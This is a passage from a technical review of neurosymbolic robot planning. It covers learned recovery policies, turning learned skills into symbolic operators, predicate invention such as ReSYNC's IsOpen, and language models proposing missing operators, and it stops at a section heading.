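It is less clear how much the guidance helps when there is no new object. A jammed lock gives the agent no new object to approach and no new action to try. In the plank-scraping task, which has a new action but no new object, random exploration was the fastest method on average.

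### Where the agent keeps what it learned

The agent stores the finished policy as another executor for `break`. In later episodes it still tries the original executor first, sees it fail, and then runs the learned one. If several operators fail, the agent learns a separate executor for each.

The planner's description of `break` never changes, so it still doesn't mention an axe. *RAPid-Learn* does not turn the policy into an operator, so at this point the agent has a *recovery policy*, which takes it from an impasse to a plannable state.

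### Letting the learner decide when to stop

*RAPid-Learn* determines in advance which states may end a repair. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent discover this instead. In the paper's simplest test, a robot has to move along a row of cells and switch on a light at the end. Its model doesn't include doors, so it gets stuck at the first one. The learner can use all the robot's skills and low-level actions, plus an action called CallPlanner, which makes a new plan from the current state and follows it until the robot reaches the goal, runs out of time or gets stuck again. The learner treats this whole sequence as a single action and receives a reward of 1 only when the light comes on.

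Counting the sequence as one action makes the reward much easier to find. Opening a door takes two low-level actions. If the robot then calls the planner, the reward arrives on the third action and, with a discount factor of 0.8, is worth 0.8², or 0.64, at the start. Without CallPlanner, the robot would still have to cross nine cells and press the switch, so the reward would arrive on the twelfth action and be worth 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09. Calling the planner too early brings no reward because the door is still shut. The learner can therefore discover which states the planner can take over from without anyone defining them.

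The learned policy also works on more than one door. The learner receives only the features of the nearest object it can interact with, so its input is similar at each door, and the robot can alternate between planning and opening doors. Li and colleagues tested it on rows of two to four doors, on a task with up to 25 connected rooms, and on one in which a robot must rotate a coffee jug before picking it up. When they removed CallPlanner, the robot got past the first obstacle in each of the three environments and then got stuck.

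Li and colleagues argue that methods like *RAPid-Learn* learn to reach only a subset of the states their own method can use, because those methods try to rejoin the original plan. This describes the aim fairly, although *RAPid-Learn* does allow some steps to be skipped. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with *RAPid-Learn* experimentally, and they acknowledge that their sparse reward could make learning much slower in complex environments. Their agent also has a single policy for everything that can go wrong, which they expect to fail when there are several kinds of obstacle. They do not consider environments where the robot could act unsafely while learning.

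### Choosing which step to return to

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) gives the learner a more specific choice. A robot arm follows a fixed sequence of hand-designed controllers to pick up a box, move it to a shelf and put it down. The researchers run this sequence in simulation, record the states in which it fails, and start training from those states. The learner can make small movements of the arm or hand control to any controller in the sequence, which then runs, followed by all the controllers after it. A handover ends the attempt. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise.

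The learner thus decides when to stop and where to rejoin the sequence. Early in training it tries all the controllers, but it soon settles on the one that works best. Each handover ends the attempt, so the reward for handing over depends only on the existing controllers, not on a policy that is still changing. Running the controllers for every handover takes a lot of computation, so a faster version trains classifiers to predict success and skips most of the runs whose outcome they predict with confidence. It still does 20 percent of these runs as a check.

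Vats and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a learner that aims for preconditions estimated beforehand from earlier runs of the controllers. The table shows how often each method completed the whole task, in percent:

| Task | Controllers alone | With RecoveryChaining | With preconditions estimated beforehand | With ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
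| Moving a loaf of bread between bins | 70 | 90 | 76 | 70 |
| Putting a box on a shelf | 51 | 83 | 56 | 52 |
| Putting a box on a cluttered shelf | 38 | 57 | 43 | 41 |

One reason for the gap is that a controller can be useful in states where nobody would have thought of starting it. If the box has tilted in the gripper after hitting the shelf, it may fall over when the robot puts it down. The robot learned to move the box deeper into the shelf and start the put-down controller there, which pushes the box against the back wall and straightens it. Preconditions estimated from normal runs would have ruled this out, because the controller normally starts outside the shelf.

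The policies also worked on a real arm, which recovered in 14 of 15 trials with a box, a mustard bottle and a can. However, the researchers designed the failure detector by hand and assume that it always stops the robot before the damage becomes irreversible. They also wrote the sequence of controllers by hand, so the experiments do not test replanning.

### Checking a plan by running it

HyGOAL, the system that Lorang, Goel and colleagues (2024) present in *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Goal-Conditioned Continual Learning in Open World Environments*, again uses a list of acceptable end states, but adds to it during training. The list starts with the states in which the failed operator's effects hold. Whenever exploration leads to a fluent state that the agent has not checked, the planner looks for a plan from that state, and the agent carries it out in the changed world. If the agent reaches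 the goal, HyGOAL adds that state to the list.

If a closed door keeps the robot from its table, *RAPid-Learn* would train it until it reached the table or achieved what the later steps needed. HyGOAL can add "the door is open" to its list of rewarded states after the robot has opened the door once and the old plan has worked from there. Every state on the list earns the same reward and each step carries a penalty of 1, so the robot learns to reach whichever state is quickest. Running the plan also catches problems that *RAPid-Learn*'s planner check would miss, such as a later step that no longer works.

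However, the agent makes this check only when a fluent changes, and it never rechecks a fluent state from which a plan has failed. If the obstacle is a crate that isn't represented in the model, pushing it aside may change no fluent, in which case the agent won't notice that the old plan would now work. The agent can still learn to complete the failed step itself. CallPlanner doesn't have this problem as long as the crate is among the features the learner observes.

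HyGOAL's policy is *goal-conditioned*, meaning it receives a goal, expressed as a set of fluents, along with the current state. The learner can still learn from an unsuccessful attempt by replaying it as though some other state had been the goal. One policy can also cover several objects, so practice at picking up a mug can help with picking up a dish.

If the learned behaviour achieves the failed operator's effects, the agent stores it as another executor for that operator. If it ends in some other state from which planning works, the agent creates a new operator, as it would for opening the door. The new operator's preconditions are the fluent state in which the failure occurred, and in the published algorithm its effects are the fluents that have changed by the end.

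Lorang and colleagues tested HyGOAL on a simulated robot arm that moves a can from one bin to another, and changed the environment five times in succession. After training, HyGOAL had a higher average success rate than a version of *RAPid-Learn* on four of the five changes. When a locked door was in the way, for example, HyGOAL succeeded 90 percent of the time and the version of *RAPid-Learn* 72 percent. HyGOAL did worse when there was a pole between the bins, succeeding 38 percent of the time compared with 66 percent. Each average comes from ten runs, and the results varied widely between runs. Starting from the weights of an earlier policy sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and in the locked-door task it reduced HyGOAL's success rate to 51 percent.

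### Trying everything else first

Reinforcement learning is an expensive way to discover that a tree needs an axe. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, built an agent that uses it only as a last resort. If an operator's preconditions unexpectedly don't hold, the agent corrects its record of the world and plans again. If only some of the expected effects appear, it corrects the operator's description and plans again. If no effects appear at all, it has five strategies, which it normally tries in this order:

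1. Record that the operator has no effects, and look for a plan without it.
2. Repeat the action, in case the failure was a fluke.
3. Add possible preconditions one at a time, satisfy each, and try again.
4. Try other operators on the same object, or operators on other objects of the same type.
5. Train a new executor by reinforcement learning.

The third strategy can solve the axe problem without any training, since the agent knows that it has to hold a tool to break other materials. This is close to what Gil's program did in the 1990s. The strategy also corrects the planner's model, so the next plan will include picking up the tool.

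Goel and colleagues first tested the learner on four changes they had designed so that none of the other strategies would work. Without the learner, the agent reached its goal in 0 to 5 percent of episodes. With it, the agent succeeded in 10, 21, 21 and 59 percent of episodes on the four changes. They then tested the whole agent on 288 changes to a Minecraft-like world, 72 of which the developers had not seen. The learner raised the overall success rate only from 64.4 to 66.6 percent, and they ran each version of the agent through the tests only once. So when an agent can revise its own model, only a small part of its success may depend on learning a new behaviour. That share depends on which changes the evaluators chose and how much time the learner had.

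This agent uses *RAPid-Learn* as its learner, with two changes. The learner gives the positive reward only after the agent has successfully carried out the new plan, and the agent stores the learned policy as a new operator. The new operator's preconditions come from the state where the failure happened, and its effects are copied from the failed operator. The copied effects describe what the old operator was for, so they may leave out other things the new policy does. In one test, where birch trees gave no rubber, the learner broke every birch tree so that the planner could choose only oaks. Goel and colleagues warn that exploration may destroy every route to the goal when actions are irreversible and the agent can't start over.

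### Building new skills from old ones

The agent can sometimes learn a repair without starting from basic movements. In Lorang, Horvath and colleagues' *Adapting to the “Open World”* (2024), a car in the CARLA driving simulator has operators for following a lane, turning left or right, and changing lanes, each with an executor learned by reinforcement learning. When a step fails, the agent tests its executors to find out how much of its driving the change affects.

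If the road is icy, all of the car's operators may fail, and the car has to relearn its low-level control for each one. If parked cars block a lane, only lane-following fails. The agent then learns a skill whose actions are its existing operators, each running for ten steps at a time. To get past the parked cars, it has to learn when to change lanes, without relearning how to steer. One learned skill can also call another.

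Lorang and colleagues' method needed about a fourteenth as much training as a version of *RAPid-Learn* when a change affected only one operator. When parked cars and black ice first appeared together, the car completed 58 percent of its journeys with no further training, about three times as many as with *RAPid-Learn*. It could combine its skill for avoiding obstacles with the control it had already learned on ice. In mist, however, *RAPid-Learn* did slightly better after training, probably because a policy made of old manoeuvres can't adjust the finer movements.

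All of this training took place in simulation, which is a problem for the whole approach. Lorang and colleagues point out that a change already in the simulator wouldn't be new to the robot, but the robot can't practise there for a change the simulator lacks. They suggest that the robot could model part of the change, train on that model, and finish learning with a few attempts in the real world, but they did not test this.

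### Is a recovery policy enough?

A recovery policy is simple. It sits under an old operator and adds nothing to the planner's model, so it can't lead the planner to build bad plans, as a mistaken operator would. The agent runs it only when the usual method has failed. If the world changes back and trees no longer need an axe, the original executor will work at the first attempt and the agent won't use the recovery policy.

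The learned policy can also handle conditions that the planner has no predicates for. In one *RAPid-Learn* task, the agent has to stand one block away from a rubber tree, place a tap next to the tree, and then extract the rubber. The policy can learn to stand one block away, even though an operator written with the existing predicates could not state that condition.

Robotics researchers still build systems of this kind. *ReCoVLA* (2026) adds recovery policies to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It trains these policies in simulation and keeps them in a library, and a detector selects one based on the type of failure. If the failure type was not in the training, no recovery policy runs and the original model continues alone. The robot in *Recova* (2026) follows recovery instructions such as "push the stuck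 ring down". When neither the task policy nor a known recovery works, a person demonstrates what to do. The benchmark *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts the test from states where something has already gone wrong, because ordinary success rates do not measure recovery separately.

The main drawback is that the agent has to fail before it can use what it has learned. The robot in the row of cells gets stuck at every door, however many it has opened before. Getting stuck at a door is a minor failure, but colliding with a shelf is more serious, and a recovery policy is useless if the failure can't be undone.

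The planner can't prepare for the problem either. If the axe is next to the crafting table, an agent that knew it would need the axe could pick it up on the way to the trees. An agent with only a recovery policy walks past the axe, fails at the tree and goes back. If a door has locked behind it, the policy may have no way to reach the axe. The planner also can't compare the repair with an alternative, because it still treats breaking a tree as a single step, even if the repair takes 80 actions and the agent could buy a log from a nearby trader.

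What the agent has learned is also hard to reuse for other tasks. *Fixing symbolic plans with reinforcement learning in object-based action spaces* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has learned to open a box. If the planner can represent the box as open, it can later plan to take something out. Otherwise the agent has to learn to open the box again. In the paper's method, the agent moves simulated objects directly, with no robot in the scene, and learns that a drawer must open before a block can come out. A separate step turns this sequence into symbolic actions for the robot, so the planner can still use the result, but the robot must already have a program for each movement, such as pulling a drawer open.

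A recovery policy is probably enough when failure does little harm and the change may be temporary. When failure does damage, or the new behaviour would be useful for other goals, the planner's model needs to include the change. By 2025, Lorang and colleagues were looking for a new operator when the planner reached an impasse. HyGOAL's earlier rule adds an operator only if the effects are different, so it misses repairs that have the same effects but need different preconditions. For example, breaking a tree may still produce a log but now require the agent to be holding an axe, which the operator must include as a precondition.

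## How does a learned behaviour become a symbolic operator?

A learned behaviour needs preconditions and effects before a planner can use it. SPOTTER derived them from its table of learned values, but a robot arm has no such table. Its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects vary continuously, so it rarely encounters the same state twice, and its policy is usually a neural network that turns each state into a movement. The network doesn't list the states from which the policy works. HyGOAL instead uses the fluents at the moment of failure as preconditions, but the resulting operator covers only that one symbolic situation. To find more general preconditions, the agent has to run the behaviour repeatedly and generalize from the results.

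### Which symbols does a planner need?

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, asked what an agent must learn about a skill before planning with it. Their robot starts with skills, each an option, but no predicates. They define a symbol as the name of a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether a state belongs to the set. "At the table", for example, names all the states in which the robot counts as being at the table. A robot could name any set of states, but most of these names would be useless for planning.

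To find useful symbols, Konidaris and colleagues begin with the symbols' purpose, which is to check whether a plan will work. Suppose the robot is in one of a set of states Z, and the plan is to run skill o₁, which can start from any state in I₁, and then skill o₂, which can start from any state in I₂.

1. The robot can certainly run o₁ if every state in Z belongs to the first start set, so that Z ⊆ I₁.
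2. Let Z₁ be the set of all states in which o₁ might leave the robot. The robot can certainly run o₂ if Z₁ ⊆ I₂.

A longer plan needs one such test for each step. The goal counts as a final step whose start set consists of the goal states. A plan is certain to work if and only if it passes all these tests, so any correct way of checking plans must be equivalent to them. The robot therefore needs symbols for the start set of each skill and a way to compute Z₁, Z₂ and so on.

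The second part can be difficult because where a skill ends may depend on where it starts. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room for each door. In the worst case, a skill takes every starting state to a different and unrelated end state, and only a complete list of start and end states could describe it.

Many skills are more predictable. A controller that drives a robot to its charging station ends there wherever it started. For such a skill, the planner can replace Z₁ with a fixed *effect set*, which contains every state in which the skill ever ends. Konidaris and colleagues call this independence from the starting state the subgoal condition. It doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as using the larger set never changes whether another skill can be said to start. When the condition holds, each skill's start set and effect set are enough to check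 any plan. Skill j can follow skill i if the effect set of i lies inside the start set of j. The robot can make all these comparisons once and then plan without returning to the underlying states. The door-walking skill also fits if the robot treats it as a separate skill for each door.

Two sets are not enough for a robot that handles objects. Picking up a cup leaves the other objects where they were, so their positions afterwards depend on their positions before. The planner also needs a *mask*, a list of the state variables that the skill changes. It can then calculate

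Z₁ = Effect(o₁) ∩ Project(Z, mask(o₁))

where Project(Z, mask(o₁)) drops whatever Z specifies about the variables in the mask and keeps the rest. This is the rule for closed-world operators, applied to measurements instead of fluents. But here the robot learns from experience which variables a skill changes, whereas in the gridworld a designer decided this.

### Learning the sets from experience

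The robot can learn each skill's start set, effect set and mask by running its skills. In each state it can tell which skills can start, and this gives it examples for the start sets. The states where a skill stops are examples for its effect set. The robot gets the mask by comparing its measurements from before and after the skill runs.

Sets learned in this way are never quite accurate, and a small error can make the planner reject a plan that works. In a simulated playroom, the agent's hand had to be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, but the learned start set for pressing the green button accepted horizontal distances only up to about 0.046 on one side. The skill for moving the hand can stop anywhere within 0.05, so its effect set is not a subset of the learned start set, and the plan would fail the test.

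Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. The effect set becomes a distribution over end states, and the start set becomes a classifier that estimates the probability that the skill can start from a given state. The probability of completing a plan is the product of the probabilities for its steps, so a plan with ten steps, each 95 percent likely to succeed, has about a 60 percent chance of being completed.

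The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a light switch. The switch controls a lamp inside the cupboard, which is so bright that the robot can't see the bottle there. They wrote the robot's skills by hand and had it run them 167 times. From depth images, joint angles and its position in the room, the robot built symbols for conditions such as the cupboard being open. It could then find a plan in about five milliseconds. To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, it first opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, turned off the lamp, opened the door, and then returned for the bottle. This order was necessary because the robot can't open the cupboard while holding the bottle, and the open cupboard door blocks the switch.

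Some of the learned effects were wrong. The operator for driving to the cupboard included a 4 percent chance of flipping the light switch, because an error in compressing one image made it look as if the switch had flipped. With so little data, a single misread transition can add a false effect to the model.

The symbols also apply only to particular objects in a particular room. Konidaris and colleagues note that a robot in an office building would have to learn separately about picking up each object in each location. They took the skills as given, but *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied their procedure to skills that an agent had learned itself. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) instead starts with existing predicates and learns skills that achieve the effects they describe. It advises against relying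 on the subgoal condition.

### Effects are the fluents that changed

An agent that already has a detector can learn operators much more easily. Bi-Model, the 2025 system of Lorang and colleagues, compares the fluents before and after each low-level action. The fluents that changed become the effects of a new operator, and those that held beforehand become its initial preconditions. The system then replaces the particular objects with variables to make the operator lifted. Bi-Model can also handle numerical quantities, such as a count that has gone up by one. The operator's cost is the number of actions the agent took to produce the change.

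An operator based on a single case has too many preconditions. When two operators have the same effects, Bi-Model merges them, removing any preconditions on which they disagree and keeping the lower cost. Suppose a robot picks up an apple on two occasions:

| | First time | Second time | Merged operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | light on, hand empty, door open | light on, hand empty, door closed | light on, hand empty |
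| Effects | holding the object, hand not empty | holding the object, hand not empty | holding the object, hand not empty |
| Cost | 40 | 25 | 25 |

The light stays on the list until the robot has picked something up with the light off, even if it could already manage in the dark. SPOTTER also shortens its lists by comparing cases, but it checks each shorter list against its learned values, whereas Bi-Model relies only on the cases it has seen.

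The merging rule can go wrong when there are two ways of achieving the same effect. If a door opens with either a key or a code, the robot may have opened it once with only the key and once with only the code. Each condition held in only one of the two cases, so the merged operator requires neither, and the planner could produce a plan that opens the door without the key or the code.

### A table behind a closed door

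Generalizing from one object to another is riskier. After picking up an apple, the agent can plan to pick up an orange it has never touched. Lorang and colleagues call the resulting model "imaginary" because the agent can plan such actions without knowing whether they will work or how to carry them out. The agent builds a new imaginary model after every novelty, since old experience may no longer apply.

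It also uses the failure itself as evidence. In their example of the closed door between a robot and its table, the detector reports that the door isn't open, but this doesn't tell the robot that the door caused the failure. All it knows is that the usual operator no longer works for this table. It therefore excludes the table from the general operator:

```
reach(?location)
  preconditions:  not (?location = table)
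  effects:        at(?location)
```

The planner can still use this operator to go to the chair or the kitchen. But it can't build an imaginary plan that repeats the failed step, which SPOTTER's planner might do when a lock is jammed.

While exploring, the robot eventually gets the door open and reaches the table. Its experience now contains a successful case in which the door was open, so it can add an operator for the table alone. Once it has worked out that the open door is what matters, the new operator is roughly:

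```
reach(table)
  preconditions:  open(door)
  effects:        at(table)
```

This operator contains no variables because the robot has evidence only about the table. If the chair is behind the same door, the general operator will still wrongly predict that the robot can reach it, and the robot will correct the model only after it fails to reach the chair too.

### Rewarding progress through an imaginary plan

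These operators have no executors of their own and are meant to speed up the training of a recovery policy. During training, the planner searches the imaginary model for a route to the goal. It might find a plan to turn on the light, pick up an object and put it in its place. An agent rewarded only for the last step may go a long time without any reward. Bi-Model therefore turns the plan into a *reward machine*, which tracks the stages the agent has completed and gives a reward for reaching the next one. The agent now gets a reward for turning on the light, then for holding the object, then for putting it in place.

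At other times, the agent receives a curiosity reward. A neural network predicts the next state, and the reward is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual next state. This draws the agent towards situations it can't yet predict, where it may find transitions for new operators.

An imaginary plan may be impossible to carry out, so Bi-Model adjusts the costs of its operators. It divides the costs of the operators in the current plan by 1.05 if the average reward over five episodes has improved, and multiplies them by 1.05 otherwise. After about 14 updates without improvement, the costs have doubled and the planner is likely to prefer another route.

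Lorang and colleagues tested Bi-Model on the same robot arm and five changes they had used for HyGOAL. It matched or beat HyGOAL and a version of *RAPid-Learn* in final success rate on all five, and learned fastest on all but the locked door, where HyGOAL was faster. Unlocking the door is a rare event, and an imaginary plan can't include it until the agent has done it once. Bi-Model therefore still depends partly on accidental discoveries, as SPOTTER did. Removing either the reward machine or the curiosity reward made the system worse overall, but the curiosity reward also caused problems in a task where the light was off. The sensor gave the same reading until the agent turned the light on, after which almost everything was surprising and the agent explored too much.

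When the policy works well enough, Bi-Model turns it into an operator for the real planner. According to the published algorithm, the policy's executor can start only in the symbolic state where the original step failed, so this tested operator applies only there. The agent also has generalized operators, but Lorang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check whether they work in the real environment, and say that it should. During training, a false operator wastes time because the agent earns rewards for following a bad plan. It would do more harm in the planner's permanent model, where it could lead the robot to attempt something impossible.

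Having many operators is also a problem, because planning takes longer and learning slows down as the imaginary model grows. Lorang and colleagues made the system replan less often, but this helped only partly. They suggest that future systems keep fewer, better operators.

### When the vocabulary is too small

Bi-Model could learn that reaching the table requires an open door only because its designers had given it a predicate for open doors. Let s₁ be a state with the door open and s₂ the same state with the door closed. If the detector d has no predicate for the difference, then d(s₁) = d(s₂), and any preconditions that hold in one state also hold in the other. An operator that applies in s₁, where the robot succeeds, therefore also applies in s₂, where it fails. A similar problem occurred in one of Bi-Model's tests, when an obstacle was in the robot's way and the detector registered too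 little for the agent to build useful operators.

In such a case, the agent needs a new predicate. ReSYNC, the system in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, learns one after learning to recover from a failure. In its main example, a simulated robot has to take a hammer out of a drawer. In the robot's original model, objects are always within reach, so the robot reaches for the hammer and collides with the drawer, which isn't fully open.

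### Learning to pull the drawer

ReSYNC starts with ten training tasks chosen to cause this failure. Ten failures are too few to train a policy, so it generates more. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the positions of the drawer relative to the hammer, samples new positions from it, and runs the plan again in simulation. It keeps the cases in which the robot fails and uses them as starting points for training.

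The robot then learns a recovery policy by reinforcement learning. In each attempt, the robot makes a fixed number of small movements, 16 in the drawer task, and then the planner takes over. The attempt counts as a success if the planner can then get the robot to the goal. As in RecoveryChaining, a classifier later predicts the result, so the robot doesn't have to run the rest of the plan each time.

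The policy receives information only about the drawer and the hammer, so it can work with another object of the same type in the hammer's place, wherever the rest of the furniture is. ReSYNC also trains a classifier that decides when the policy should stop. The robot now has a new skill, Pull, but the planner can't use it yet because it has no operator for that skill.

### Inventing a predicate without labels

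To describe Pull, the planner needs a predicate that is true only when the drawer is open. Training a classifier for this normally requires labelled examples, but nobody has told the robot which states count as open, or even that openness matters.

ReSYNC solves this with IVNTR, a method that Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*. IVNTR guesses how each skill affects an unknown predicate before it has any idea what the predicate means. The guess is a list with an entry for each skill: +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. Here is a guess that would fit an open drawer:

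| Skill | Guess | What the classifier should return |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | +1 | False before, true after |
| Reach for the hammer | 0 | The same before and after |
| Grasp the hammer | 0 | The same before and after |

The guess supplies the training signal. For an entry of +1, the classifier should return 0 (false) before the skill runs and 1 (true) afterwards. For an entry of −1, it should return 1 before and 0 afterwards. For an entry of 0, training only penalizes a difference between the two values.

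A neural network then looks for a property of the objects that behaves as the guess predicts. For the guess in the table, that property could be how far the handle sticks out. If no property fits, the network's error on examples held back from training stays high, and ReSYNC discards the guess. ReSYNC doesn't have to try every possible list because it allows non-zero entries only for the new skill, the skill that failed, and the skill that comes after the recovery. Each of these entries has three possible values, which leaves 26 guesses for a given combination of object types, not counting the one in which nothing changes.

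Several predicates may pass this test, including some that are useless for planning. ReSYNC chooses among them with a procedure adapted from *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022). It adds one predicate at a time to the model, learns operators from the recorded skill executions, and scores them by whether the planner can reproduce the skill sequences in the data and how much it has to search. ReSYNC keeps the predicate that improves the score most and repeats the process until no remaining predicate improves it.

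In the drawer task, this should produce a predicate the researchers call IsOpen. It is an effect of Pull and is now a precondition for reaching for the hammer. The planner can then have the robot open the drawer before reaching for anything, rather than after the collision.

### Is the drawer open, or is the hammer in an open drawer?

The training data supports more than one explanation of why pulling the drawer helped. Every time the robot pulled the drawer, the hammer was inside. A predicate meaning "the hammer is in an open drawer" would therefore fit the data as well as IsOpen, and would work equally well for getting the hammer out.

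The difference matters when the robot has to put the hammer into the drawer. The drawer must be open before the hammer goes in, so a planner that required HammerInOpenDrawer as a precondition would need the hammer to be inside already. Telling the two predicates apart takes an example of an open drawer without the hammer:

| Situation | IsOpen | HammerInOpenDrawer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed drawer with the hammer inside | False | False |
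| Open drawer with the hammer inside | True | True |
| Open drawer with nothing inside | True | False |

ReSYNC creates such examples in simulation through relational data augmentation. It has already fitted a distribution to the drawer's position relative to the hammer before pulling, and it now fits another to the position afterwards. It then samples from both with other objects in the hammer's place. Some samples have an open, empty drawer next to the spot where an object should go, and others have a closed drawer that the robot must pull for a new reason. The robot plans and acts in these situations, using Pull when it fails, and adds the successful transitions to its data.

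This is a kind of experiment, similar to how LIVE put balls on different plates to find out why a move had failed. However, ReSYNC requires a simulator in which it can put the drawer in any position. A real robot would have to set up each situation itself.

### How well the new operators generalize

The researchers tested ReSYNC in four simulated environments. In Cluttered Drawer, the robot retrieves or stores the hammer. In Icy Transport, a car-like robot carries objects through doorways with icy or muddy ground. In Blocked Stacking, a robot stacks blocks around obstructions. In Rearrange, a mobile robot moves household objects to places that large objects are blocking. Training proceeds in stages, each with a new kind of failure. The unseen tasks put familiar obstacles in new places, such as next to a block's destination instead of next to the block itself.

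They compared ReSYNC with RecoveryChaining, which had the same learned skills but used them only after detecting a failure. Another version learned predicates and operators from the recovery data alone, without augmentation. The table shows average success rates on unseen tasks, in percent:

| Environment and stage | ReSYNC | Without augmentation | RecoveryChaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered Drawer, first stage | 96 | 59 | 1 |
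| Icy Transport, first stage | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| Blocked Stacking, first stage | 76 | 70 | 4 |
| Rearrange, first stage | 57 | 48 | 0 |
| Cluttered Drawer, second stage | 72 | 27 | 14 |
| Icy Transport, second stage | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Blocked Stacking, second stage | 84 | 17 | 24 |

RecoveryChaining did much better on the kinds of tasks it had trained on. In the first stage of Blocked Stacking, for example, it succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for ReSYNC. It had learned to recover but couldn't use the skill before a failure occurred. In the unseen drawer task, the robot has to put the hammer into a closed drawer. If it reacts only to failure, it reaches the drawer holding the hammer, and it never practised pulling in that situation. With an operator for Pull, the planner can have the robot open the drawer before picking up the hammer, or put the hammer down before opening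 the drawer.

The first-stage results are the fairest test of augmentation. It made a large difference in the drawer and on ice, but only 6 points in Blocked Stacking and 9 in Rearrange. The gaps are much wider in the second stage, but the comparison version there also lacked the part of ReSYNC that retrains old predicates when a new skill disturbs what they describe. The gain from augmentation doesn't seem to depend on the Gaussian distributions. In a preliminary test, the researchers instead drew random states and kept those that matched the expected predicate values. This raised success on unseen tasks from 44 to 76 percent on ice and from 59 to 73 percent with the drawer, but it was slow and let in some unsuitable states.

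Another comparison tested a version of an earlier system, Deep Skill Graphs, that gives every skill two predicates, one for its effect and one for its precondition. In the theory of Konidaris and colleagues, a similar pair of symbols is enough for subgoal skills. This version used the same augmented data and network design as ReSYNC, but succeeded on only 3 to 33 percent of the unseen first-stage tasks. The researchers who built it blame the fixed structure, which limits what the predicates can express and often leads to plans with unnecessary steps. The theory is about checking plans once a robot has accurate symbols for skills of the right kind, so the result doesn't contradict it. But a vocabulary that can be used to check a plan isn't necessarily good for finding plans, or for applying a skill to new objects.

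### Testing ReSYNC on a real robot

In the real-world test, a robot arm builds a tower of Lego blocks, with one block stuck in the corner of a box. During training in simulation, the robot fails to pick up this block and learns to move it out of the corner without grasping it. The unseen tasks have a different goal, and the block's position now causes a failure when the robot tries to insert one block onto another. By the time a reactive robot detects the failure, it can no longer recover. ReSYNC's planner predicts that the insertion will fail and has the robot move the block first.

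ReSYNC performed about as well as RecoveryChaining on the training tasks and better on the unseen ones. It also did better in a longer version of the task, in which the robot had to remove a lid and put the finished tower in a drawer. Each test used only ten starting arrangements and three training runs. Planning was generally reliable. Most failures occurred during insertion, when errors in the camera's estimate of a block's position led the robot to misplace it. The learned skill also sometimes failed, for example when the gripper got stuck in a gap.

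ReSYNC needs someone to choose training tasks that cause useful failures in a sensible order, although reversing two stages of Blocked Stacking made little difference. The robot must also recognize that it has failed and identify the object responsible. In simulation, it identifies the object by measuring contact forces. The recovery policy receives information about only the objects involved in the failure, so it can miss other relevant things, such as another object in the way.

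### Old predicates or new ones?

SPOTTER and Bi-Model describe new behaviour with the designer's predicates. These were enough for the blocked door, because the model already had a predicate for the blockage and lacked only a way to clear it. Using the designer's predicates also keeps operators fairly easy to check. A person can read that reaching the table requires open(door) and understand that condition, even if the operator lists a hundred irrelevant ones.

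A new predicate is worth the extra trouble when the old ones can't separate the states where a skill works from those where it fails, but it is harder to check. IsOpen is the researchers' name for a neural network that takes in measurements and returns a number. To find out whether it means that the drawer is open, someone has to look at the states in which it returns true. The original training data would not have been enough to rule out that it means HammerInOpenDrawer instead. If the network's output is wrong, the planner starts from a false description of the world, even if its operators are accurate.

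The designer's predicates can be unreliable too. When the researchers added noise to the original classifiers in Blocked Stacking, ReSYNC discarded some of them and learned replacements, with no significant loss of performance. Konidaris and colleagues' earlier robot learned its entire vocabulary from its skills. ReSYNC keeps the predicates that work and adds others only if they help the planner, so people have fewer new ones to interpret.

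## Can a language model name the missing operator before learning starts?

SPOTTER, Bi-Model and ReSYNC write a new operator only after the agent has got past the obstacle at least once. A robot arm that learns by trying out movements may never manage to open a drawer. Yet most people could say, without trying anything, that the robot needs a way to pull the drawer open. Large language models learn a lot of this everyday knowledge from their training text, so some recent systems ask one for the missing operator before learning starts. The planner checks whether the proposed operator would complete a plan, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to produce the operator's effects.

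Earlier work trained policies for operators that already existed. *LEAGUE* (Cheng, 2022) starts with handwritten operators and trains a policy to achieve the effects of each. A successor, *LEAGUE++* (2024), adds a language model that writes the rewards, but Lu and colleagues point out that it still needs a complete set of operators. In their system, the language model also supplies the missing operators.

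### Asking for one operator at a time

In the hardest of Lu and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot arm needs a coffee pod inside a closed drawer, but its operators only cover picking up a pod from the table. The system starts with the planner's full model, the list of objects (now including the drawer), the current state and the goal. Lu and colleagues assume that the existing predicates can describe the missing action and that the robot can recognize the new object. For example, the robot can classify a drawer as a kind of container and detect whether a container is open.

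The system then builds an operator in five steps:

1. It gives the language model the current state, the goal and the existing operators, and asks for the name of at most one missing operator and the objects involved.
2. It fills in the preconditions automatically by copying every current fluent about those objects.
3. The language model lists the effects in the order in which they should happen.
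4. The system collects five such proposals and keeps the most common one.
5. It replaces the particular objects with variables.

For the drawer, the result looks roughly like this:

```
open-drawer(?d)
  preconditions:  not open(?d)
                  not grasped(?d)
  effects:        grasped(?d)
                  open(?d)
```

The planner now searches for a plan that uses the new operator. If it finds none, the system works out which states the robot could reach with its operators, including the new one, and queries the language model again for each one. The drawer task needs a second operator, for taking the pod out, because opening the drawer doesn't put the pod in the gripper. Once both operators have been added, the planner has a complete plan, although the robot has not moved and can't yet carry out either new operator.

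### What the planner's check can't rule out

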